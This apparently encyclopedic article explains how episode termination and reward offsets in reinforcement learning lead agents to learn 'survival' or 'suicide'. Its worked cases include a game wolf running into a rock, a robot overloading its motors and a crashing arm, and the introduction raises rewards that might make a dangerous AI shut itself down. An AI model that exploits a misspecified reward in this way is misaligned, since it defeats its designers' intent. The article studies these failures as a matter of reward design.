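# Episode termination, reward sign and learned survival or suicide in reinforcement learning agents

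## Episodes, terminal states and the value of stopping

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Training is usually divided into episodes, which end when, for example, a player loses the game or a robot reaches its goal or falls down. By convention, the program earns nothing after an episode ends. Designers often leave this convention unstated, but it can affect what the program learns as much as the rewards they choose deliberately. If the program receives a small penalty at every moment, it may learn to end the episode quickly, by crashing if necessary. A small bonus at every moment may instead teach it only to keep the episode going. Theorists have derived both tendencies for an idealised agent, and some have asked whether a suitable choice of rewards could lead a dangerous AI system to shut itself down.

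### The agent and its return

In reinforcement learning, the agent is the learning program and the environment is everything it acts on. At each discrete time step, the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In the standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

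Suppose a walking robot has two states, upright and fallen. While upright, it can stride or shuffle. A stride ends in a fall with probability 0.1 and a shuffle with probability 0.01. The designer gives the robot a reward of 1 for every stride or shuffle, including one that ends in a fall.

The agent's objective is the return, the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, in which each later reward counts for a little less. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, writes it as

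G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9. A robot that takes three steps and falls on the third has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. A robot that never fell would have a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

Chance makes the return vary from run to run, so the theory compares policies by value, which is the expected return from a given state under a given policy. For a robot that always strides, the value V of being upright satisfies

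V = 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × V + 0.1 × 0).

The striding robot receives a reward of 1 for the step. Nine times in ten it is then still upright, in a position worth V, and one time in ten it has fallen and receives nothing more. With a discount factor of 0.9, V is about 5.26. The same calculation for a robot that always shuffles gives about 9.17. The shuffle is worth about three-quarters more than the stride, even though the designer set no penalty for falling and gave both gaits the same reward per step. The whole difference comes from rewards that the robot misses after a fall.

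### Episodic and continuing tasks

An episode is one run of the agent from a start state to a terminal state, where the run ends. Tasks that divide into episodes are called episodic. An episode's length can depend on chance and on the agent's own choices. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a conversation with a chatbot, which either party's replies may prolong or cut short. Other tasks, called continuing tasks, have no natural end, such as regulating the temperature in a chemical plant for as long as the plant operates. In these tasks a plain sum of rewards can grow without limit, so theorists either keep γ below 1 or replace the sum with the average reward per step.

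The robot's physical behavior does not determine which description is right. Suppose a helper sets the robot back on its feet immediately after each fall and the designer keeps adding up the rewards. The robot then earns 1 at every step forever, so every policy is worth 10, whether or not it leads to falls. Under the episodic description, the same falls lower the value of striding to 5.26 because the designer has chosen to stop counting rewards at a fall.

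### The absorbing state

Episodic and continuing tasks seem to need different formulas, since one sum stops at a last step T and the other does not. The usual way to bring them under one formula is to pretend that an episode never stops. When the agent reaches the end, it enters an absorbing state, one that leads only back to itself whatever the agent does, and every step spent there has a reward of zero. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, set this out formally before they turn to agents that learn by imitating an expert. With r_k for the reward at step k, the return from step t splits into two parts:

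∑_{k=t}^{∞} γ^{k−t} r_k = ∑_{k=t}^{T} γ^{k−t} r_k + ∑_{k=T+1}^{∞} γ^{k−t} × 0.

The terms after the last step are all zero, so the infinite sum equals the sum up to that step. For the robot that falls on its third step, 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0 + 0 + … is still 2.71.

The equality also holds in the other direction. A designer who stops adding rewards when an episode ends in effect gives the agent a reward of zero for the rest of time, whether or not they mean to. Kostrikov and colleagues observe that many imitation-learning methods contain this assumption implicitly. The reward after termination doesn't have to be zero. If the absorbing state had a reward of c at every step, entering it would be worth c/(1 − γ), and the return from the last step of the episode would be r_T + γc/(1 − γ). With c = −1 and γ = 0.9, lying on the floor would be worth −10, and the robot's last step would be worth 1 −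 9 = −8 instead of the usual 1. Whether zero is neutral depends on what the agent could have earned by continuing.

A terminal state has a value of zero however the episode ends. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the open-source library of that name, which provides a standard interface between training environments and learning algorithms. Termination there is a signal that depends on the state the agent has reached and typically marks success or failure at the task. Towers and colleagues represent both outcomes as entry into an absorbing state with zero reward. A robot that crosses the finishing line and a robot that breaks its leg therefore have the same future return. If the designer wants the agent to prefer finishing, the rewards before the end or on the final step have to differ, for instance through a large penalty for breaking a leg.

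### Where the zero enters the code

Few learning programs literally simulate an endless stay in an absorbing state. Many do not even wait for the episode to finish before they learn from it. They bootstrap, which means that they estimate the value of a state from the current estimate for the next one. After each step the program computes a target

y = r + γ(1 − d)V(s′)

and moves its estimate for the state it has just left some way towards y. Here r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, V(s′) is its present estimate of that state's value, and d is a flag that equals 1 if s′ is terminal and 0 otherwise. On an ordinary step d = 0 and the target is r + γV(s′). On a terminating step d = 1, the whole second term disappears, and the target is r alone. The factor (1 − d) is where the zero enters the code.

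For example, the striding robot's estimate for being upright is 5.26. If it takes a stride without falling, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5.26, or about 5.74. If it falls, the target is 1. Weighted nine to one, the two targets average 5.26, so the estimate stays the same on average, as a correct estimate should.

The flag is also needed because V is usually a neural network, which returns a number for any input, including the sensor readings of a fallen robot. The program learns only from states in which the agent took a step, and the robot takes no step after a fall, so no update corrects the network's number for a fallen robot. Without the factor (1 − d), this arbitrary number would enter the target for every step that ends in a fall and spread backwards into the estimates for earlier states.

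OpenAI's *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, a tutorial on an algorithm for agents with continuous actions such as motor forces, uses the same formula but replaces V(s′) with the highest value of Q(s′, a′) over the next actions a′. Q is the value of taking a particular action in a particular state. The program stores each step as a record of state, action, reward, next state and flag d, and trains the network on old records. Python treats "true" as 1 and "false" as 0, so the code can use (1 − d) as it appears in the formula. The flag should be true only when the episode ends as part of the task, not when it is truncated by an outside cut-off such as a time limit.

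One can read the product γ(1 − d) as a single discount factor that equals γ on ordinary steps and zero on the last one. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) builds a general theory on this reading. Its first example is a row of three states with a reward of −1 per step and no discounting. Moving right from the third state ends the episode, and the next episode begins in the first state. The classical picture adds a fourth, absorbing state that the agent can never leave, so in practice the software has to "teleport" it back to the start. White instead moves the agent directly from the third state to the first and sets the discount factor on that transition to zero. When the agent always moves right, the three states have values −3, −2 and −1, as in the classical picture. With a discount factor of 1 on that transition, the rewards would keep adding up around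 the loop and their sum would fall without limit.

White attaches the zero discount to a transition rather than to a state. If every arrival in the first state ended the return, an agent that stepped back from the second state to the first would also appear to have finished, with a penalty of 1, without going near the goal.

White's experiment with a simulated taxi shows how the same error affects behaviour. The taxi has to collect a passenger at one platform and deliver them to another. It receives a penalty of 1 for each step other than a successful pick-up or drop-off, and a small additional penalty for turning. White placed a zero discount on the state in which the taxi stands at the first platform with the passenger aboard. The resulting policy picked the passenger up, drove one square away, returned, and repeated this indefinitely. Returning to the platform incurred a penalty of 2.6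 before the zero discount excluded all later penalties, while driving to the destination incurred a larger one. The episode actually continued and the penalties kept accumulating, but the calculation that selected the policy ignored everything after the next visit to the platform.

### "Death" and "suicide" as technical terms

Part of the literature calls the end of an agent's interaction its death. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) define death for very general agents, which they model as functions from the history so far to an action. An agent dies when the environment stops sending it percepts, each of which is an observation together with a reward. The function then has no new input, so the agent takes no more actions. They also consider a death-state, a trap in which the agent receives the same percept for ever. Because the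 agent's actions there have no effect, the observation makes no difference, but the reward determines the value of dying when the agent compares its options. They prove that, for an agent that maximises value, receiving no more percepts is equivalent to entering a death-state with a reward of zero. This result generalises the absorbing-state convention.

Some researchers call an action suicidal if it leads to certain death. For agents that learn in episodes, "suicide" can cover any learned behaviour that ends an episode the agent could have continued, such as a robot throwing itself to the floor. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also uses the term "suicidal" in discussing the behaviour of agents whose rewards are all negative.

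Neither word refers to anything the agent experiences. The zero after the end is a term in a sum, and the agent never receives it. Death in this sense does not destroy the program either. A robot in training may die many thousands of times, and each time the software returns it to the start with everything it has learned so far. This is how it learns to estimate how much reward it loses by falling. The estimate need not include any idea of death. Martin and colleagues point out that an agent can take its own death into account effectively without representing it explicitly. The striding robot is a simple case, since it has only a lower number for the gait that makes it fall more often.

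That zero is the best outcome available to the agent if all the other rewards are negative, and the worst if they are all positive. Martin and colleagues describe these cases with rewards between −1 and 0 and between 0 and 1, respectively. A designer can turn the second scale into the first by subtracting 1 from every reward.

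## How adding a constant to every reward changes whether an agent wants the episode to end

Subtracting the same number from every reward can change which gait is better for the walking robot. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.9, striding is worth 5.26 and shuffling 9.17. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes both gaits worth zero. Subtracting 2 makes the reward −1 per step, so striding is worth −5.26 and shuffling −9.17. The robot then does better by striding, because it falls sooner and the fall ends the negative rewards.

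### Why the length of the episode matters

Call the added constant c, the reward offset. In a continuing task the agent receives it at every step forever, and it adds

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

to the return. This amount is the same for every policy and from every state, so any policy that was better than another stays better by the same margin. The robot whose helper sets it back on its feet is an example. An offset of −2 lowers its value from 10 to −10 whichever gait it uses.

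In an episode with T rewarded steps the offset stops when the rewards stop, and it adds

c(1 + γ + … + γ^{T−1}) = c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ).

The agent's actions can influence T, so the offset can now favour one policy over another. With γ = 0.99, it adds about 9.6c to the return of a 10-step episode, 63.4c to that of a 100-step episode and 100c to that of an episode that never ends. A positive c therefore favours long episodes and a negative c favours short ones. If chance also affects the length, the expected amount added is the expected value of the same expression.

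Discounting limits the effect of adding a constant c to every reward. With γ = 0.99, the offset adds only about 0.7c more to the return of a 1,000-step episode than to that of a 500-step one, because rewards far beyond the horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps count for little. Without discounting, the offset adds cT to the return of an episode of T steps, which grows without limit as T increases. If every episode has the same length whatever the agent does, as in a game of exactly 200 moves, the offset adds the same amount to every policy's return and does not change which policy is best.

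Multiplying every reward by a positive number, including the zero reward after termination, multiplies every return by that number and preserves their order. Adding a constant raises or lowers every reward during the episode but leaves the reward after termination at zero.

### A choice between staying and ending

Suppose an agent can either stay, for a reward of r per step, or end the episode at once for a single reward of −50. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying forever is worth r/(1 − 0.99) = 100r.

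With r = −1 per step, staying is worth −100 and ending the episode is worth −50, so the agent ends it. Adding 2 to every reward makes r = +1, so staying is worth +100, ending is worth −48, and the agent stays. The offset adds 200 to the value of staying but only 2 to the value of ending, because ending takes one step. Martin and colleagues prove that the same reversal occurs in AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent that learns any computable environment.

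Staying for n steps and then ending is worth 100r + 0.99^n × (−50 − 100r). If ending immediately beats staying forever, the bracket is positive, so the value falls as n grows and the agent should end immediately. If staying forever is better, the bracket is negative, so the value rises with n and the agent should never end.

The agent's choice changes at r = −0.5, where continuing forever gives a return of −50, the same as ending the episode. When r is between −0.5 and 0, the agent continues even though every step has a negative reward, because ending would give a lower return. In general, the agent compares the value of continuing with the reward for ending, so the sign of the per-step reward determines the choice only when the reward for ending is zero.

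### The 4×3 grid world

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence has a well-known example in which the agent's best route changes with the per-step reward. The lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) present it with the grid turned upside down. The grid has three rows of four squares, and the agent starts at the top left. The good exit, worth +1, is at the bottom right, and the bad exit, worth −1, is directly above it. A wall fills the second square of the middle row. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. An agent that bumps into a wall stays where it is. Rewards are not discounted, and every square except the exits has the same reward R.

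Gao describes five ranges of R, the reward for each step. When R is very negative, the agent heads for the nearest exit, even the bad one. When R is somewhat less negative, it takes the shortest route to the good exit and accepts the risk of slipping into the bad one. At R = −0.04, it takes the longer way round the wall. When R is negative but almost zero, it takes no risk of slipping into the bad exit. When R is positive, it avoids both exits because every further step adds reward.

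aimacode's *Making Complex Decisions*, the online exercises for the textbook's chapter, asks for every value of R at which the best policy changes. Its hint is that the value of a fixed policy is linear in R. Without discounting, that value is the average reward at the exit plus R times the average number of steps, so R acts as an offset in exactly the way derived above. Adding the same constant to the exit rewards as well would change no comparison between policies that reach an exit, since each of them collects an exit reward once.

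An agent in the second square of the top row, just right of the start, can go right and then down past the bad exit, which takes 5.07 steps on average, or back through the start and around the wall, which takes 7.93. The short route ends at the bad exit about 13.5% of the time and the long route about 1.4%, so their average exit rewards are 0.729 and 0.973. If each step gives reward R, the expected returns are 0.729 + 5.07R for the short route and 0.973 + 7.93R for the long one. These are equal at R = −0.0850. Below that, the short route is better because the penalty for the long route's 2.86 extra steps outweighs its higher average exit reward.

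Solving the equations for every square gives nine thresholds.

| As R rises past | Square | Change in the best action |
|---|---|---|
| −1.6497 | left of the bad exit | from stepping into the bad exit to moving down towards the good one |
| −1.5643 | top row, third | from right, towards the corner above the bad exit, to down |
| −0.7311 | start | from right to down |
| −0.4526 | corner above the bad exit | from dropping into the bad exit to moving left |
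| −0.0850 | top row, second | from the short way to the long way |
| −0.0448 | top row, third | from the short way to the long way |
| −0.0274 | left of the bad exit | from down to left, into the wall |
| −0.0221 | corner above the bad exit | from left to up, into the outer wall |
| 0 | all squares | from seeking the good exit to avoiding both |

An agent that starts at the top left heads for the bad exit whenever R is below −1.5643. The two moves into walls near the top of the range are deliberate, because an agent pushing left against the wall can only stay put or slip up or down, never into the bad exit. It may wait many turns for a slip, which is worthwhile only if the penalty per turn is very small.

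Gao's notes agree with the table at −0.0850, −0.0221 and 0 but give −1.6284 and −0.4278 for the other two boundaries they list. The value −0.4278 can be checked in the corner above the bad exit, where dropping into the exit and moving left are equally good only when the square to the left is worth −1. That square is worth 0.729 + 3.821R, which equals −1 at R = −0.4526. At R = −0.4278 it is worth −0.905, so moving left is still better than dropping into the exit.

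The notes also say that the agent to the left of the bad exit moves down however negative the step reward R is, because the good exit is better on average. That is true only when R is above −1.6497. At R = −2, stepping into the bad exit is worth −3.57 and moving down is worth −3.84. Neither correction changes the overall pattern.

### A measured reversal

The grid world's best policies come from solving equations, but Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, tested how learning agents respond to shifted rewards. In one task, the agent had to keep a simulated double pendulum balanced, with rewards that are normally positive and at most 10 per step. In a second version, Kobayashi subtracted 10 from every reward, making them zero or negative, and kept the usual value of zero after termination.

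Kobayashi trained twelve models in each version, with different random seeds, for 2,000 episodes each. The average score was 5,500.9 with the original rewards and 35.6 with the shifted rewards. With a second learning algorithm, the average fell from 8,662.3 to 35.5. These scores must be on the original scale, since a sum of the shifted rewards couldn't be positive. With the shifted rewards, the standard deviation across the twelve models was 0.1 for one algorithm and 0.0 for the other, so they all failed in nearly the same way. With the original rewards, it was in the thousands, because some models learned much better than others.

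Kobayashi attributes the agents' letting the pendulum fall to the value of zero assigned after termination, which overvalues failure when all other rewards are negative. Kobayashi also states that adding an offset to the rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but this is wrong in a task that the agent can end. If every step gives a negative reward and no reward follows termination, falling quickly can be the best policy. The agents that let the pendulum fall may have correctly solved the problem that the shifted rewards defined.

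Kobayashi's remedy is to set the value after termination below the value the program estimates for continuing. With the shifted rewards, this raised the two algorithms' scores to 6,019.9 and 8,132.1. Because the remedy makes every ending look bad, it suits episodes that end in a fall better than tasks with a natural finish. On a simulated reaching arm with negative rewards, it lowered one algorithm's score from −8.6 to −11.4, which Kobayashi attributes to slower convergence.

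### Paying the offset after the end

There is an exact correction for anyone who wants to shift the rewards without changing the best policy. The offset has to continue in the absorbing state. An episode with T rewarded steps then receives c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) before it ends. The payments after the end, worth c/(1 − γ) on entry, come to γ^T c/(1 − γ) when discounted back to the start. The sum is

c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) + γ^T c/(1 − γ) = c/(1 − γ).

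The two terms in γ^T cancel, leaving the amount that the offset adds in a continuing task, which does not depend on the length of the episode.

In the two-action example with r = −1, ending the episode was worth 50 more than staying. Adding 2 to every reward, including those in the absorbing state, makes staying worth 100. Ending is now worth −48 for the last step plus 0.99 × 200 = 198 for the absorbing state, or 150 in all. The agent still ends the episode because ending is still worth 50 more.

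A program that bootstraps can apply the correction without simulating the absorbing state by using r + c + γc/(1 − γ) instead of r + c as its target on a terminating step. But Kostrikov and colleagues found the corresponding formula much less stable than treating the absorbing state as an ordinary state in their imitation-learning method, where the program learns the absorbing state's reward.

The formula also requires γ to be less than 1. In the undiscounted grid world, an endless series of rewards of c has no finite sum, so a designer would have to fix a horizon longer than any episode and give the agent c for each unused step.

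The correction restores the ranking of policies that held before the shift, but the designer still has to judge whether that ranking was right. A designer who sets a reward of −1 per step from the outset has chosen a zero point, just as one who subtracts 2 from a reward of +1 has. When the reward was −1 from the outset, there may be no earlier version to restore.

### Potential-based shaping

Designers often want to add a reward that is more informative than a constant, such as a small one for getting closer to the goal. This is called reward shaping, and if done carelessly it can teach the agent unintended behavior. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, recounts that early experimenters gave positive rewards in one area of the state space and found that the agent could collect more reward by returning there again and again, since leaving carried no penalty.

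Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

An agent gains reward when it enters a state with high potential but loses it again when it leaves, so going in a circle earns nothing extra. According to slides from a University of Toronto course, shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. Action values fall by this amount under any policy, so nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal.

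Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Apart from potential-based shaping, and multiplying rewards by a positive number and adding a constant as in utility theory, any transformation may produce a worse policy unless one makes further assumptions about the environment. Some changes may still be harmless in a particular environment, such as adding a constant when all episodes have the same length. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by characterising all the transformations that preserve the optimal policies.

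In a continuing task, adding a constant c to every reward is equivalent to potential-based shaping, which also explains why the offset is harmless there. If every state has the same potential Φ, the shaping reward is F = (γ − 1)Φ, so setting Φ = c/(γ − 1) gives F = c on every step. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out this equivalence in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. In an episodic task, the equivalence fails at the last step. Grześ derives the reason by adding up the shaping rewards over an episode.

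Suppose an episode passes through states s_0, s_1, …, s_N and stops at s_N. Each potential between the first and the last appears in the sum twice, once with a plus sign when the agent enters the state and once with a minus sign when it leaves. These terms cancel. If U is the original return, the shaped return is

U + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0).

The last term is the same for every episode that begins in s_0, so it can't affect the agent's choice. The middle term depends on where the episode ends and how many steps it takes, and the agent can influence both.

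Grześ gives an example with two terminal states. Entering the first brings a reward of 0 and entering the second a reward of 100, so the agent should choose the second. If the first has a potential of 1,000, the second a potential of 10, and the state before them a potential of 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, where γ is the discount factor. The agent then wrongly chooses the first state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

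The solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. The shaping reward on the last step then subtracts whatever potential the agent has accumulated. Ng, Harada and Russell had left the shaping reward in goal states undefined, since the agent takes no action there. Grześ shows that this is not enough, because the potential of a goal state also enters the reward for the step that leads into it. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward for that step to zero, but this also failed because differences between the potentials of the preceding states could mislead the agent in the same way.

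Adding a constant c to every reward is equivalent to shaping with a potential Φ = c/(γ − 1) in every state, including the terminal one. Grześ's formula then gives a return of U + c(1 − γ^N)/(1 − γ), where the second term depends on the episode length N. If the terminal potential is set to zero instead, the shaping reward on the last step becomes −Φ(s), or c/(1 − γ). This equals c + γc/(1 − γ), the offset for the last step plus the discounted value of receiving c forever afterwards, so setting the terminal potential to zero has the same effect as the absorbing-state correction.

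Sun and colleagues (2022) showed that adding a constant to every reward is equivalent to starting the agent with optimistic or pessimistic value estimates, which changes how much it explores. Müller and Kudenko agree but criticise them for not mentioning that the same shift can change the optimal policy when it applies to every step, including those into terminal states.

Setting the terminal potential to zero preserves the optimal policy but can make learning harder. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, the last step then receives an extra 100, while every other step receives an extra 1. An agent early in training may therefore learn to end the episode in any way it can. With c = −1, the last step receives an extra −100, and the agent may learn to avoid every ending, including the goal. Müller and Kudenko warn that large terminal shaping rewards can have both effects. They advise caution with constant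 reward shifts when episodes are short or when it matters which terminal state the agent reaches.

Potential-based shaping can't create an incentive to finish at the goal. That incentive has to come from the original rewards, for instance a larger reward on the step that reaches the goal.

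## Step penalties and agents that end the episode early

Many designers combine a goal reward with a step penalty, a constant negative reward for each step, so that the agent finishes quickly. This negative reward offset makes every ending more attractive, including a crash. Whether crashing is the agent's best option depends on the distance to the goal, the reward there and the penalty for crashing.

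### Why designers charge for time

Discounting already favours speed. With γ = 0.99, a goal reward of 10 is worth 6.05 from fifty steps away and 5.47 from sixty, so the agent does better by taking the shorter route even without a step penalty. But the difference is small, and an agent that has never reached the goal has learned nothing about the reward there. A step penalty affects its learning from the first step. If the agent's value estimates start at zero, each visit to a state lowers the estimate for that state. Unvisited states then look better, so the agent explores more widely.

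Robot designers also use step penalties for practical reasons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robot Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (2022) uses small rewards and penalties on each step to reduce the training time a robot spends on inefficient exploration. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a simulated robot arm has to reach a target among pillars. A penalty of 0.05 per step discourages long detours, so the arm has to balance a short path against a safe one.

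### When crashing is the best choice

Suppose the goal is N steps away, each step costs 1, and the agent receives G when it arrives. Going to the goal is worth

V = −(1 − γ^N)/(1 − γ) + γ^N·G.

The first term is the sum of the discounted step penalties, and the second is the discounted goal reward. With γ = 0.99, N = 50 and G = 10, the penalties total 39.5 and the discounted goal reward is 6.05, so V is about −33.4.

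Suppose there is a wall beside the agent, and a collision ends the episode with a single penalty P. Crashing immediately is worth −P, so the agent does better to crash whenever P is below 33.4. A designer who set the crash penalty to 10 to match the goal reward would make crashing worth over 23 more than going to the goal.

The table gives the value of going to the goal for other distances and goal rewards, with γ = 0.99. Where the value is negative, going to the goal is better than crashing only if the crash penalty is larger in magnitude.

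| Steps to the goal | G = 10 | G = 50 | G = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.5 | 35.7 | 80.9 |
| 50 | −33.4 | −9.2 | 21.0 |
| 100 | −59.7 | −45.1 | −26.8 |
| 200 | −85.3 | −79.9 | −73.2 |

A larger goal reward helps a nearby agent much more than a distant one, because discounting reduces the reward with every step. For reaching the goal to be worth more than crashing without a penalty, the goal reward G has to exceed about 65 when the goal is 50 steps away, 173 at 100 steps and 646 at 200. The same reward settings can therefore make one agent walk to the goal and another, which starts further away, hit the wall.

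Rearranging the formula for γ = 0.99 gives V = −100 + 0.99^N·(G + 100). V always stays above −100, the value of receiving −1 per step forever, so a crash penalty of 100 is enough to make crashing worse than going to the goal from any distance. Without discounting, going to the goal is worth G − N, which has no lower limit as N grows, so the penalty has to exceed N − G for the most distant starting point.

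### Why the problem is worse early in training

Suppose the designer sets the crash penalty at 50. This is above 33.4, so going to the goal is the best policy from fifty steps away. An untrained agent doesn't go to the goal, however. It moves more or less at random and might stumble on the goal on one step in 500. With q = 1/500 for that chance, the value of wandering satisfies

V = −1 + γ(q·G + (1 − q)·V),

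which gives about −81.8. An immediate crash, at −50, is a large improvement. Accidents help this agent too. If it also blunders into the wall on one step in a hundred, its value rises to −67.4, because each accident cuts short a run of step costs.

Many learning algorithms estimate an action's value from what the current policy earns afterwards, so they will favour the wall here. An agent that hits the wall within a few steps rarely travels far enough to find the goal, so its estimate for continuing has little chance to rise. More training or exploration may fix this, because the goal is the better choice. But with a crash penalty below 33.4, more training would only make the agent crash more reliably.

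### The wolf and the rock

A wolf in a simple computer game became a famous example of this behaviour on the Chinese internet. According to ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, the wolf received 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for running into a rock and lost 0.1 for each second of delay. After 20,000 training iterations, its designers found it was getting worse at catching sheep. It had learned that it lost fewer points by running into a rock and dying than by chasing sheep and failing to catch them.

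The numbers are consistent with this explanation. With no discounting and only one sheep, a catch after t seconds scores 10 − 0.1t, which is better than an immediate crash for any t below 110. A chase that never succeeds scores lower than hitting the rock immediately once it lasts more than ten seconds. If a chase takes thirty seconds whether or not it succeeds, chasing is better only if the wolf catches the sheep more than 20% of the time, so an unskilled wolf should hit the rock.

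Sdust, one of the designers, said in a video that the main problem was too little training, and that the wolf learned to catch sheep after more iterations. This is plausible because, under these rewards, a wolf that can hunt does better by hunting. More training would not have worked if the rewards had made hitting the rock the best choice for every wolf.

The evidence for the wolf case is second-hand. ChinAI, Jeff Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese, summarises a Xinzhiyuan article based on Sdust's description. People sometimes retell the story as a student project, but ChinAI refers to researchers and game designers. Its summary gives the rewards and the number of iterations but no catch rates or episode lengths. Much of the story's popularity came from readers who saw their own burnout in the wolf, so its popularity is not evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

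### Robots that learned to fail

In a better-documented case, Kobayashi hung a physical robot, a chain of five motorised joints, from a bar and trained it to swing widely with all its joints moving together. The reward formula gave between −4 and 0 at each step, with values closer to 0 for wider, faster and better synchronised swings. An episode ended in failure when the current in any motor exceeded 1 ampere, and otherwise after 300 steps, or about 15 seconds. There was no separate step penalty, but rewards that are always negative have the same effect.

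Kobayashi tested three methods, with three trials of each. The first used the usual value of zero after termination, and the robot learned to reach the excessive current as quickly as possible. The second ignored termination and bootstrapped from the network's value estimate for the failed state. The robot again failed repeatedly, because the reward didn't depend on the current and so nothing discouraged it from drawing too much. Only Kobayashi's own method, which lowers the value after termination, produced the synchronised swing.

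The robot arm among the pillars is a more ambiguous case. When collisions ended the episode in preliminary runs, the arm collided in every training episode unless the designers added a term based on an artificial potential field, a common way of steering robots away from obstacles. At each step, the arm received a penalty of 0.05 plus its distance from the target, and the final version of the reward included a penalty of 0.2 for a collision. If the preliminary runs used the same collision penalty, the fixed 0.05 alone would have added up to it in four steps, and the distance penalty would have made crashing worthwhile even sooner. But an arm that had failed to learn to steer would also have collided every time. Runs without the step and distance penalties would be needed to tell the two explanations apart.

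Negative rewards learned from demonstrations can also encourage an agent to end episodes early. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found that, in one task, such rewards shortened episodes but lowered the success rate.

An agent can also escape further penalties by waiting for the time limit, instead of crashing into a rock like the wolf. *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examines simulated pedestrians whose reward depends on the energy they use. Standing still uses some energy each second, and walking at the most efficient speed uses exactly twice as much. If the goal is a twenty-second walk away at that speed, a pedestrian uses less energy by standing still when the episode lasts less than forty seconds.

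### Larger penalties for failure

The obvious remedy is a larger crash penalty, and the break-even formula gives the size needed. With a step penalty of 1 and γ = 0.99, a crash penalty of 100 makes an immediate crash no better than wandering forever. This amounts to applying the step penalty in the absorbing state after a crash, while keeping the reward at zero in the absorbing state after the goal.

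*Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) applies this kind of continuing penalty to a planning problem, where a program computes a robot's route instead of learning it. The robot has to get past two obstacles and a wall to reach a goal, and after it hits the wall it receives an additional penalty at every stage. Under one planning method, the robot hit the wall when this penalty was 1 per stage and avoided the wall when it was 100.

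Some designers penalize ending an episode early far more than they reward reaching the goal. In *Learning Dynamic Weight Adjustment for Spatial-Temporal Trajectory Planning in Crowd Navigation* (2024), a robot crossing a crowded corridor receives 50 at the goal and a negative reward at every time step. The penalty for a collision is 50 or 150, depending on its speed. Two conditions can also end an episode early, with a penalty of 1,500, thirty times the goal reward. With a penalty this large, the robot is unlikely to end episodes to avoid the step penalty. However, the value network must then represent very large losses alongside small differences between routes, which can make learning harder.

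A very large crash penalty can discourage the agent from trying at all. Suppose again that the goal is fifty steps away, and that each attempt to reach it has some probability of crashing immediately. With a crash penalty of 100, an attempt is always better than wandering forever. With a penalty of 1,000, staying put forever is better if the agent would crash in more than about 7% of attempts, which it probably would early in training.

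The crash penalty also determines how much risk a trained agent should accept. If a safe route takes seventy steps, a fifty-step route is worth taking at a penalty of 100 as long as the chance of an immediate crash is below about 18%. At a penalty of 1,000, the limit is about 1.3%. The lower limit may be more sensible for an expensive robot, so a designer shouldn't choose the penalty only by asking how much is needed to stop deliberate crashes. An agent can also be too cautious. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* describes methods that consider only the policies with the lowest chance of failure as too conservative. These methods chose a slower route round one obstacle.

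A designer can also make the crash penalty grow with the distance left to the goal. With G = 10, the break-even penalty is 0.5 at ten steps from the goal and 59.7 at a hundred, because crashing farther from the goal avoids more step penalties. *gym-gazebo2, a toolkit for reinforcement learning using ROS 2 and Gazebo* (2019) includes a robot-arm task in which a collision returns the arm to its initial pose and incurs a penalty that grows with the arm's distance from the target.

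For the simulated pedestrians, *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation* proposes a more exact version. A pedestrian that hasn't arrived when the episode ends gets a penalty equal to the energy needed to walk the remaining distance in a straight line at the most efficient speed. The total penalty for standing still for the whole episode is then the energy of the full walk plus the energy spent standing, so standing still can't be better than walking directly. However, the designer has to know how much energy the remaining walk would take, and the straight-line estimate is too low when there are obstacles in the way. Making every episode more than twice as long as the walk avoids the calculation but slows training.

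### Smaller step costs

Lowering the step cost reduces the incentive to crash without raising the crash penalty. In the original example, with N = 50 and G = 10, a step cost of 0.1 raises the value of going to the goal from −33.4 to 2.1. An agent that can reach the goal then has no reason to crash, even if crashing carries no penalty. The untrained agent that finds the goal with probability 1/500 on each step still has a negative value, about −6.7, but a crash penalty of 10 is now enough to make crashing the worse choice.

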